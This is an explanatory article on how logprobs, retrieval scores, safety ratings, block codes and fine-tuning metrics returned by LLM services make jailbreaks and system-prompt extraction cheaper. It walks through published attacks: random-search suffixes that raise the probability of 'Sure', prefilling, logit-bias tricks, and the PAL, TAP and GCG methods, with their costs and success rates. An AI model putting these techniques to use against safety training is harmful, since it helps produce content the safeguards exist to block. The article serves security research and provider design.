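# How Scores, Rankings and Fine-Tuning Feedback from LLM Services Can Help Attackers

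## What does an LLM service reveal besides its answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Many companies that sell products built on LLMs rent access to the models from a service provider, such as OpenAI or Google, instead of running them themselves. The company's software sends a request over the internet through the provider's application programming interface (API), and the provider's computers send back a response. The company is the application developer, and the person typing into its product is the end user.

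An LLM service often returns other information along with its answer, called auxiliary outputs or metadata. This can include the probability of each word, a relevance score for each document that a search step found, a rating of how harmful the text looks, or a list of the tools the model used. Developers want these outputs because a wrong answer alone gives them little information about what went wrong. An attacker can use the scores as feedback. If a score rises after a small change to the input, the change probably helped, and the attack may need fewer tries.

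### One request, step by step

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's support assistant, "Can I get my money back for the flight I cancelled on Tuesday?" The airline's software adds instructions to be polite and answer only questions about bookings, then sends everything to the LLM provider.

A separate program may check the passenger's text for harmful content. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) calls such a program a guardrail, which it defines as an algorithm that takes the model's input or output and determines whether and how to step in. OpenAI offers one that gives a text a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, including harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm. The airline can ask for these scores alongside the answer, but the scores don't block any text by themselves.

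Next comes a search. The model may never have seen the airline's refund rules, so the service looks them up, and the model answers from what the search finds. This design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many such systems use semantic search, in which software turns each text into a long list of numbers, an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Treating the lists for a query *q* and a document *d* as vectors, the software can measure how alike they are by the cosine of the angle between them:

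sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's search service, gives an example of how searching by meaning can find text that a keyword search would miss. For the query "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 has a keyword similarity of 0% and a semantic similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has a keyword similarity of 40% and a semantic similarity of 28%. The service splits each uploaded file into overlapping chunks, 800 tokens long by default, and searches the chunks.

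Each chunk can come back with a retrieval score, which measures relevance to the query. It is not the probability that the answer is right. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *The threshold score does not return a result*, a developer posted the record of one search: four chunks, all from a file called Onboarding.md, with scores of about 0.40, 0.34, 0.06 and 0.06. The best match in that search scored 0.40, which tells the developer nothing about a 40% chance of anything. (The record comes from OpenAI's Assistants API, which the company shut down in August 2026. Its current file search also scores results from 0 to 1.)

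The refund depends on the passenger's booking as well as on the rules, so the model has to look up the booking in the airline's systems. An agent is software that lets a model take steps like this in a loop, choosing an action and then acting on the result. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, plans over several steps, calls external tools or runs code, and updates its memory according to what happened. Every pass through the loop can leave a trace that records which tool the model chose, what it sent to the tool and what came back. Many current models also generate long reasoning before they answer, and a service may return a summary of it.

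Then the model produces the answer, one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a model predicts, often a word or part of a word. The log-probability, or logprob, of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.9 has a logprob of about −0.11, and one with probability 0.01 has a logprob of about −4.6, so numbers closer to zero mean likelier text. Logarithms are convenient here because probabilities multiply along a sentence and logarithms add. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

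log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Dividing the sum by *n* gives an average, so long answers don't score lower merely for being long. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, the reference page for what Google's Gemini models return, lists this average alongside the values for single tokens. Google recommends the token values for debugging and spotting possible fabrications. A developer in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted logprobs as a cheap confidence signal for a program that sorts texts into categories.

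### Training and attacks

Before offering a model, a provider trains it on a vast body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The part that teaches refusal is safety training. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training was meant to prevent. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven small open models, and none of the plainly harmful requests succeeded. When they wrapped the same requests in a jailbreak called AutoDAN, one model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied in 54% of cases under its default settings. That percentage is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under a study's own criterion.

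Prompt injection has a different victim. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's or the developer's, and doesn't need to take part in the conversation. The text can be in a document that the airline's search step will fetch, or in the description of a tool that the agent might choose. If the service passes only the top ten search results to the model, a planted document ranked fortieth never reaches it, so an attacker might care about a retrieval score.

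Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The interface for this is a fine-tuning endpoint. Google offers one for two of its smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as a preview, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026); OpenAI is withdrawing its own. Fine-tuning services commonly report training metrics, so that a customer can tell whether the training is working, and the central metric is the loss. For a target text of *n* tokens it is usually

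L = −(1/n) [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

which is the average logprob with its sign reversed. The important difference is who chose the text. Logprobs in an ordinary response describe tokens that the model produced or nearly produced. A loss describes how unlikely the model finds a text that the customer wrote, and the customer can write anything.

### White-box, black-box and gray-box access

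Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can calculate exactly how each change to an input alters the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers. Gray-box access falls between the two, but researchers disagree about how much it includes.

Park and colleagues use the term "gray-box" narrowly. Their example is an attack that reads token logprobs without access to the model's gradients (the calculations that white-box attackers rely on). They class PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes jailbreak attempts and uses the target's replies to write better ones, as black-box.

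Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, classify the same attack as gray-box. They call a method gray-box if it builds its attack by calling the victim model's API at least once, whatever the API returns. Their black-box methods are mostly ready-made templates that work on many models without adjustment. They also count "limited fine-tuning privileges" as white-box access, although a customer who fine-tunes a model through an API never sees the model's weights. Software testers often use "gray-box" differently, for someone with partial inside knowledge, such as design documents or an ordinary user's login.

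A "gray-box attack success rate" in one paper and a "black-box" rate in another may describe attackers with identical access. From here on, gray-box access means access to the model's answers and to some auxiliary outputs or controls. PAIR is black-box under this definition because it needs only the model's replies, however many it collects. An attacker who reads logprobs, retrieval scores, safety ratings or an agent's trace has gray-box access, and so does one who can use a fine-tuning endpoint, because the endpoint is a control. Reading a provider's public manual does not count as gray-box access. The definition covers attackers with very different capabilities, so the label matters less than the particular output the attacker can read.

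### What providers return in late 2026

Logprobs are disappearing from the strongest models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it announced in its *Changelog* (2026) that the model does not support them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers working with any model in the family to drop the request for logprobs unless they set reasoning effort to "none", a setting available on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI treated the previous generation in a similar way. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quoted the API's error message for some GPT-5 models, which gives the type of model as the reason and does not mention attackers: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

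Google also no longer returns logprobs for its Gemini 3.X models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked on Google's forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none when Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and was told that the change is intended. Google's reference page still lists the logprob fields, so anyone who audits the service by reading that list will overestimate what the newest models return. Sending a request and checking the response is safer.

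By contrast, OpenAI began returning safety scores with answers in June 2026. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, lists what a developer can add to a response, and OpenAI's *File search* gives the search defaults.

| Auxiliary output | Provider | What the developer gets | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token logprobs | OpenAI | Logprob of each token and of its likeliest alternatives | On request, at reasoning effort "none"; unavailable for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |
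| Token logprobs | Google Cloud | Logprob of each token, leading alternatives, and an average | Gemini 2.5 Flash; not the Gemini 3.X models, by the reply to J_Kvt |
| File-search results | OpenAI | File name, retrieved text, relevance score from 0 to 1 | Only on request |
| Direct search of a document store | OpenAI | Chunks, similarity scores and source files; 10 results by default, 50 at most | Standard part of the result; the developer can set a minimum score from 0 to 1 |
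| Confidence that a source supports a claim | Google Cloud | Score from 0 to 1 for each source | Gemini 2.0 and earlier; an empty list from Gemini 2.5 on |
| Likelihood that a web search would help | Google Cloud | Score from 0 to 1 | Only with Google Search grounding and dynamic retrieval on |
| Safety ratings | Google Cloud | Probability and severity of harm by category, each as a level and a number | Fields for answers and for blocked prompts |
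| Moderation scores | OpenAI | Score from 0 to 1 by category, for the input and the output | On request |
| Reason for blocking a prompt | Google Cloud | A code, and a readable message | When a filter blocks the prompt |
| Reasoning content | OpenAI | Reasoning tokens in encrypted form | On request |
| Reasoning summary | OpenAI | A summary of the model's reasoning | A setting for reasoning models |
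| Agent history | OpenAI | Messages and tool calls from a single turn | Agents API, in public beta |

The retrieval rows show that OpenAI gives out quite different amounts of information about searches of the same kind of document store, depending on how the developer runs them. By default, OpenAI's file search returns an answer with references to files but no scores, and the developer has to ask for the search results in the request. A direct query to the document store returns similarity scores by default, because the search results are the answer.

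### Who sees the numbers

The application developer receives everything in the table. The passenger who asked about a refund sees a few sentences and perhaps a link to the refund policy. Any retrieval scores the airline requested go to its server, and they help an outside attacker only if the airline's product passes them on.

Developers pass some of this extra information on to users, deliberately or by accident. A product might print "87% match" beside each source because users like it. A web page might receive the whole response but display only part of it, and anyone can read the rest with the browser's inspection tools. Safety scores can also leak indirectly. In the forum thread *New feature*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff explains that the moderation scores are there to help developers decide whether to show generated content to users. If the airline replaces every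 answer that scores above 0.5 with an apology, the passenger can tell whether an answer scored above 0.5 without seeing the score.

An attacker can also be a developer, which matters for nearly every attack in this field. Anyone who can open an account with a provider can see what that provider shows its customers. For outputs that depend mainly on the model, such as logprobs, this undoes much of the protection gained by hiding them from end users. The attacker can tune a jailbreak on their own account, using every number available there, and then try it on the airline's assistant, although the airline's own instructions and filters may still make it fail. Retrieval scores depend on the airline's documents as well as on the search software. An attacker's own account gives scores for the attacker's own files, which help only as far as those files resemble the airline's. At a fine-tuning endpoint,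 the attacker is already the customer, so hiding the training metrics from end users would not protect anyone.

These outputs all work as designed, but they can still help an attacker. Security people might call this a functional weakness, and Google's block codes are a good example. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* presents the codes as an explanation of why the service rejected a prompt, and Google's reference page includes separate codes for a blocklisted term and a suspected jailbreak. A developer whose honest customers keep running into the filter needs this information, because if the cause is a blocklisted word, the developer can take it off the list. An attacker who receives the same code learns which defense caught the attempt and can leave the rest of the prompt alone. If Google removed the codes, both the attacker and the developer would have to guess why a prompt was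 blocked.

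## How does a number attached to an answer make an attack cheaper?

Suppose an attacker has a prompt with ten blanks, each with twenty candidate words, and exactly one combination gets past the model's safety training. If the attacker learns only whether each try worked, a failure rules out one combination and gives no hint about the rest. Trying all 20¹⁰ (about 10¹³) combinations at a thousand per second would take about 325 years.

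Now suppose the service also returns a score that counts the correct words. The attacker can try all twenty words in the first blank while keeping the other nine fixed, keep the word with the highest score, and move on to the second blank. Ten blanks with twenty tries each make 200 tries at most, which would take a fifth of a second at the same speed. Because the score lets the attacker solve one blank at a time, the maximum number of tries is the sum of the options for each blank rather than their product.

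Pass/fail feedback is sometimes much more informative than this. *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on copying the hidden instructions of commercial agents, describes a service that compares a quantity the customer controls with a secret cutoff between 0 and 1, and reports only which side it falls on. An attacker who halves the remaining range with each query can locate the cutoff to within 1/2048 after ten queries. If the attacker has to fix all ten queries in advance, the worst-case error is at least 1/22.

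Halving works because each answer eliminates half of the remaining possibilities. With the ten blanks, nearly every answer is "no" and eliminates only one possibility in 10¹³. So feedback is more useful when the possible replies divide the remaining possibilities more evenly, and when the attacker uses each reply to choose the next query.

### Why real models are less tidy

Words in a real prompt affect one another. A word that lowers the score by itself might raise it in combination with another, so an attacker who changes one word at a time can get stuck at a prompt that no single change improves. Scores are also noisy, because a model that picks its words partly at random can respond differently to the same prompt. Finally, the score is usually only a proxy for success, such as the probability that the answer will open with "Sure", and the model can still refuse in the next sentence.

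Other differences from the toy case help an attacker who has no score. Many different prompts may work, so blind guessing is more likely to succeed. A refusal also often explains what the model objected to, and PAIR, the attack in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, relies on these explanations. The gap between attacks with and without scores is therefore much smaller in practice than the gap between 10¹³ and 200, and only experiments can show how large it is.

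### Scores and labels in older attacks

Before LLMs were common, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how to copy models from simpler services that returned a confidence value with each predicted label. Logistic regression, for example, computes its confidence from a weighted sum of *d* input features. Each confidence value gives the attacker one equation, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all *d* + 1 unknown parameters. Attacks that used only the labels could still copy models closely, but for some types of model they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

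The terms "score-based" and "decision-based" come from work on image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A score-based attack uses the classifier's confidence in each category, while a decision-based attack uses only the final label (*QEBA*, 2020). *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presented an early decision-based attack, the Boundary Attack. Its changes to the picture were about as small as those made by attacks with full access to the model, but it took many more steps.

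In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked one image classifier while restricting what it returned. The median attack took 11,550 queries with the probabilities of all categories, 49,624 with only the top category and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The label-only attack thus needed about 230 times as many queries as the attack with all the probabilities, and it succeeded 90% of the time. To build a score from labels alone, it added random noise to a picture many times and counted how often the wanted label came up, since a picture that the classifier places firmly in a category keeps its label under more noise. Label-only methods have since improved, and *ADBA* (2024) reports high success rates with few queries.

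### Bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to turn this trade-off into a formula for LLMs. They write *Z* for everything the attacker sees from one query: the answer, plus any probabilities or visible reasoning. They write *T* for the target property, which is what the attacker wants to know. The mutual information between the two measures how much seeing *Z* reduces the attacker's uncertainty about *T*, on average:

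I(Z; T) = H(T) − H(T | Z)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the service reports the toss truthfully, I is 1 bit, and if its reply has nothing to do with the toss, I is 0. Kaneko and Baldwin's main theorem is that an attacker who accepts a probability ε of failure needs at least this many queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z; T)

They allow for attackers who adapt each query to earlier replies, in which case I is the most that any single query can reveal. If the theorem is right, a provider can estimate how many bits a new feature leaks and calculate the minimum number of queries an attacker would need. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, recommends using the formula this way. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula unchanged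 to compare attacks that extract personal data from an agent's memory.

### What the experiments found

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They set the attacks three tasks:

- jailbreaking the model;
- extracting its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it;
- "relearning", or recovering an article that the researchers had made the model forget.

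They ran the attacks under four disclosure settings: the answer alone, the answer with token probabilities (which they call logits), the answer with visible reasoning, and all three together.

Two of the attack methods were adaptive. PAIR passed each reply, with any reasoning or average probability score, to the model that wrote the next attempt. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), like the search through ten blanks, goes through a string of tokens position by position, and at each one keeps the token that most favors agreement over refusal. When the service returned no probabilities, GCG estimated them by sampling answers repeatedly, much as Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt a score from labels. The third method repeatedly paraphrased the original request and ignored the replies. The researchers capped every attack at 2,000 queries.

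With answers alone, attackers needed about a thousand queries. Token probabilities cut that to about a hundred, and visible reasoning to a few dozen. These figures are rough, and the paper isn't consistent about them. In its results section, exposing both signals reduces the number of queries by about a factor of ten. In its conclusion, the median jailbreak falls from "thousands of queries to tens", which is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000.

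The researchers also plotted the number of queries (N) against the estimated information per query (I), both on logarithmic scales. If N is proportional to 1/I, the points fall on a line with a slope of −1. The average slope for each model was between −1.03 and −0.97 for the adaptive attacks and between −0.32 and 0.26 for paraphrasing.

The striking match for adaptive attacks is a weaker test of the theorem than it looks. The contrast with paraphrasing follows from the design, because an attacker who ignores token probabilities needs the same number of queries whether or not the service returns them. The paraphrasing points therefore can't follow the line.

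Part of the inverse relation may also be arithmetic. In these measurements, *T* is a flag for whether the attack succeeded, and a flag that almost never changes carries little information. Its entropy is 0.011 bits if one try in 1,000 succeeds and 0.081 bits if one in 100 does. The attack with the higher success rate needs a tenth of the queries, and its replies can carry about seven times as much information about the flag, even if the attacker learns nothing from them.

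Nobody can calculate I exactly for a real LLM, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model to estimate it in three ways, each designed to give a value no higher than the true one, and took the largest of the three. They call the result conservative, but for a provider it is the opposite, because I is in the denominator and underestimating the leak overstates the number of queries an attacker needs.

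They also found that making a model's output less random reduced the estimated leak and raised the number of queries needed for an attack. This effect may depend on the attack, because Cui and colleagues found that theirs worked about as well on GPT-5.4 at low randomness settings.

### Checking the minimum

The theorem covers every attacker and every *T*, so one counterexample refutes it. If *T* is a fair coin toss and the service reports it truthfully, then *Z* equals *T* and one query reveals *T*. But I is 1 bit, so for ε = 0.01 the formula gives a minimum of log₂(100), or about 6.6 queries.

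Noisy replies cause the same problem. Suppose each reply about the coin is wrong 40% of the time, independently of the others. Then I is only 0.029 bits, and the claimed minimum is about 229 queries. But an attacker can use a sequential test, repeating the question until one answer leads the other by 12. This takes about 59 queries on average and gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. Even an attacker who fixes the number of queries in advance can get by with a majority vote of roughly 130 replies.

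The proof begins correctly with Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of guessing *T* wrongly to the uncertainty that remains about it. For a *T* with two possible values,

h(ε) ≥ H(T) − N · I

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. In words, N replies can remove at most N · I bits of the original uncertainty, and an attacker who is wrong no more than ε of the time can have at most h(ε) bits left. Kaneko and Baldwin then point out that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), which is true, and conclude that N · I must be at least log₂(1/ε). That doesn't follow. Substituting the larger quantity gives only

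N · I ≥ H(T) − log₂(1/ε)

and for the coin toss the right-hand side is about −5.6, so the inequality tells us nothing. The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contains the same step. Solving Fano's inequality for N gives a minimum that does hold:

N ≥ (H(T) − h(ε)) / I

The numerator can never exceed 1 bit when *T* has two possible values, because identifying the value takes at most 1 bit, not 6.6.

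| Replies about a fair coin, ε = 0.01 | Information per reply | Claimed minimum | Corrected minimum | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 bit | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 0.029 bits | 229 | 32 | About 59 on average |

*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on how many independent samples are needed to tell which of two sources produced them. The limit is log₂(1/ε) divided by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the sources are. When the two values of *T* are equally likely, this divergence equals I(Z; T). So an attacker who can collect independent replies never needs more than the number that Kaneko and Baldwin present as the minimum, apart from rounding up.

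Their treatment of larger secrets is sounder. If *T* has K equally likely values, they derive

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

and Tsai and colleagues prove an equivalent result for adaptive attackers. In the toy search, K is 20¹⁰, so the secret contains about 43.2 bits. A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values and can carry at most about 3.5 bits, so no strategy can identify the combination with 99% reliability in fewer than 13 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin go on to replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε), which lowers the minimum from 13 to 2. The result is still true in this case, but it no longer depends on the size of the secret, which is the main reason the search is hard.

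### What survives

The inverse relation between information and queries holds when replies are noisy and *T* has two values. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) describes the established result that the number of samples needed depends, up to a constant factor, on a measure of distance between the two sources. When each reply reveals little, that distance is roughly proportional to the mutual information, so doubling the information per reply roughly halves the number of queries.

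The constant factor matters if a provider uses the formula to set query limits. Researchers at MBZUAI suggest that a service that reveals more can compensate by limiting each user's queries. In the example with 40% errors, a provider might allow 200 queries per account because it believes an attacker needs 229. But an attacker's majority vote over 199 replies would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

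Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a sudden change, in which leaking even a little information reduces the number of queries an attack needs from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). Their formula contains no such jump, because halving I doubles N however small I already is.

The idea that graded signals are worth more than yes-or-no ones has better theoretical support. Richter and colleagues compared a classifier that uses the full strength of each sample with one that reduces each sample to a single vote and takes the majority. For a divergence of *d*, the number of samples that suffices grows as 1/*d* with full strengths and 1/*d*² with votes. With *d* = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give about 660 and 92,000 samples, respectively. These are worst-case guarantees, and the gap is often smaller. It is large when a score is occasionally decisive and otherwise useless, because an attacker who sees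 the score can wait for the decisive reply, while a majority vote gives that reply the same weight as each of thousands of random guesses.

The measured query counts don't depend on the theorem, so they are still evidence that these particular attacks needed fewer queries when they could use probabilities and visible reasoning. The models tested are now well behind the strongest ones.

### Is a jailbreak a search for a hidden value?

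The theory treats an attack as an attempt to learn something. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes between attackers who want to infer information and jailbreakers, who want to force a particular output. Extracting a system prompt fits the theory fairly well because the prompt is fixed and hidden, and each reply may reveal part of it.

For a jailbreak, *T* is hard to define. MBZUAI gives the example "will this prompt succeed?", but the answer can differ for each prompt, and the attacker learns it by sending the prompt. In the toy search with pass/fail feedback, the service always answers this question correctly, yet the search can still take 10¹³ tries because the attacker lacks information about the prompts they haven't tried.

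*T* could instead stand for the complete list of prompts that work. That list is fixed and hidden, at least for a model that always responds to the same prompt in the same way, but the attacker needs only one working prompt and may already have it, as with the AutoDAN jailbreak in Park and colleagues' tests. A minimum number of queries based on how much an attacker has to learn therefore can't rule out success on the first query. A score's usefulness to a jailbreaker depends on how well it predicts which untried prompts will work, and the mutual information between a reply and its own success flag doesn't measure that.

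## What have token probabilities and safety scores allowed attackers to do?

A model computes a probability for every token that could open its answer, even when it is about to refuse. Suppose an attacker makes a forbidden request, and the model gives "I", the start of "I can't help with that", a probability of 0.99 and "Sure" a probability of 0.0001. The attacker rewords the request, and the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.001. The model still refuses, and someone who sees only the answers would need a thousand requests, on average, to get one "Sure". But an attacker who can read the logprob of "Sure" sees that it has risen from −9.2 to −6.9, and so learns from a single request that the new wording helped.

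The first word matters because an answer that opens with "Sure, here is" is more likely to continue with help than with a refusal. Attackers therefore choose an agreeing opening *y* and look for extra text *s* that makes the opening as likely as possible when they add *s* to the harmful request *x*:

maximize over s: log p(y | x, s)

This is only a proxy for what they want. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, write the real aim as a sum over every possible answer *y*:

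P(harmful | x, s) = Σ P(harmful | y) · p(y | x, s)

Nobody can calculate this sum for a real model, so attackers instead target the probability of one opening sentence and hope that a harmful answer follows. In one of the team's experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 37 of 50 requests produced harmful answers, but only 6 of those 37 began with the exact sentence the attack targeted. Some of the others went straight to the harmful content. Pushing the model toward one form of agreement had also made other forms more likely.

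### Random search

The best-known attack of this kind, from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), combines a handwritten prompt template with a suffix. The template is a page of instructions that pushes the model to agree, with a gap for the harmful request. The suffix is a string of tokens at the end that usually means nothing to a human reader. A program changes a few tokens of the suffix at random, checks the logprob of "Sure" as the first word of the answer, keeps the change if the logprob went up, and repeats. This method, called random search, doesn't need access to the model's weights.

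OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the search would have had no logprob to use if "Sure" had ranked lower. The template usually made "Sure" likely enough to appear. The team also found that a suffix that worked on an easy request was a good starting point for a harder one. When the search started from such a suffix, most requests to the open model Llama-3-8B took fewer than 200 steps.

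They tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. The results are now history, but they show how much of the work the template did:

| Model | Template alone | Template and random search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
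| GPT-4o, with a template adapted to it | 72% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% |
| R2D2, with the standard template | 8% | 12% |
| R2D2, with a different template | 90% | 100% |

Logprobs added nothing on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the template already worked every time. The template never worked by itself on the Llama models, where the attack needed random search to succeed. Random search barely helped against R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist attacks that add a strange suffix to a request, until the team switched to a template that showed the model an example of a harmful answer. That template alone succeeded 90% of the time.

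It is harder to tell how much the attack on GPT-4o relied on logprobs. The standard template failed on all 50 requests, and adding random search barely helped. The adapted template succeeded on 36 of the 50 (72%) before any search, and random search, which uses logprobs, added the other 14. But Andriushchenko and colleagues had used GPT-4o's logprobs on one example request while rewriting the template by hand, so some of the 72% also depends on logprobs.

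The search also gets many more tries than the template alone, so the table can't isolate the value of the logprobs. A fairer test would compare the search with an attacker who makes the same number of random changes without seeing any scores.

The reliability of GPT-4 as the judge is a smaller worry. When three other judges rated the strongest attacks on ten of the models, none gave a success rate below 86%. But a score of 10 doesn't always mean that an answer would be useful to a criminal. GPT-4 gave a 10 to some answers from Claude 2.1 that repeated the template's list of steps without filling it in.

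### Models that returned no logprobs

Anthropic's Claude models didn't return logprobs, so the team couldn't run random search on them. Instead, they tried a suffix they had found using GPT-4's logprobs. With up to 100 tries per request, it succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% to Claude 3 Haiku and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus.

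The suffix's contribution varied a lot between models. On a single try, adding it to the template raised the success rate from 0% to 68% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 48% to 96% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In both cases, one company's logprobs helped people attack another company's model. For Claude 2.0, the rate went from 92% to 90%, so the suffix didn't help.

The other, simpler route was prefilling, a feature of Anthropic's API that let a customer write the first words of Claude's answer. An attacker could type "Sure" themselves instead of searching for a prompt that made Claude likely to say it. Combined with the template, prefilling succeeded on every request for every Claude model in the study. Claude 2.1 was the most resistant. The attack worked on 14% of requests on the first try and on all of them within 100 tries, although the judge's mistakes inflate the final success rate.

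Prefilling is a control rather than an output, so a provider that audits only what its service returns would miss it.

### Queries and costs on commercial APIs

Two papers from February 2024 measured how much it cost to attack a commercial model by reading its logprobs. In both, the attackers also ran an open model on their own computers as a surrogate. They used it to cheaply find promising changes to the suffix or discard poor ones, and paid the commercial service to score only the best candidates.

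In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tried to make OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct output particular harmful sentences word for word, which is harder than an ordinary jailbreak. They spent $80 in total on 574 target sentences, succeeding on 79.6% with at most 10 cents per sentence and on 86.0% with at most 20 cents. Not all of this success was due to feedback, because the starting prompt produced 28% of the sentences before the search began. A good starting prompt also mattered for the rest. When the team started from random tokens on the first 20 sentences, they succeeded on only two.

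The same paper compares attacks with and without access to the target's scores. The researchers attacked an open model, Vicuna 7B, using a larger one, Vicuna 13B, as the surrogate. When they optimized the prompt entirely on the surrogate, they never got the target to produce the exact sentence. When they could also read the target's scores, they succeeded 38.8% of the time. Even a closely related model was too different to replace feedback from the target, at least for a goal this precise.

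Sitawarin and colleagues saw something similar in their PAL attack. As the search made the agreeing opening more likely on the target, its likelihood on the surrogate often stayed the same or fell. Training the surrogate further on the target's replies made the two likelihoods move together again.

They compared PAL with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a successor to PAIR that uses only the target's replies. In TAP, one language model writes the jailbreak attempts and another grades them. The costs below are averages per successful jailbreak at January 2024 prices and include renting computers to run the surrogate.

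| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | TAP, replies only | 80% | 23 | $1.34 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | PAL, with logprobs | 84% | 2,800 | $0.40 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | TAP, replies only | 58% | 29 | $1.68 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | PAL, with logprobs | 74% | 6,100 | $0.88 |

PAL, the attack that used logprobs, needed over a hundred times as many queries as TAP but was cheaper. Most of PAL's queries returned a single token, while TAP used GPT-4 to grade whole answers. If TAP ran to its limit, it cost $5.34, of which $4.21 went to the grader and 2 cents to the model under attack.

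This is consistent with Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that adaptive attacks need fewer queries when they can use probabilities, because they varied the information available to the same attack, while PAL and TAP are different attacks. A well-tested persuasive argument can make more progress in one query than a random change to a suffix, even if the attacker sees a score for that change. A query count is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's costs, and a query limit that stops PAL might not affect TAP at all.

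The advantage of logprobs was clearest on Llama-2-7B, an open model with unusually strong safety training for its time. To simulate a commercial service, the researchers gave PAL only the information that OpenAI's API would have returned. PAL succeeded on 48% of the requests, compared with 26% for a version without the surrogate and 4% for TAP.

In a separate experiment, the team compared attacks that use this kind of feedback with attacks that also use the model's weights. They attacked Llama-2-7B with an improved version of GCG, the attack that goes through a string token by token, and measured how often it forced the exact opening. It succeeded 94% of the time when it used the weights to choose promising changes, and 78% when it chose changes at random and used only the resulting scores.

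### Which of these attacks could someone still run?

Neither 2024 attack would work today in its original form. At the time, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, and an agreeing word usually wasn't among them. Both teams got around this with logit bias, a feature that lets a customer make a chosen token more or less likely. They boosted the token until it appeared in the list, then calculated what its logprob would have been without the boost. Other researchers had used the same combination of features to recover parts of the models themselves. In March 2024, OpenAI changed the API so that the bias no longer affects the returned logprobs. Hayase and colleagues noted that May that attackers could still infer the hidden values, but at a much higher cost.

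Random search with a template survived the change because it didn't use logit bias.

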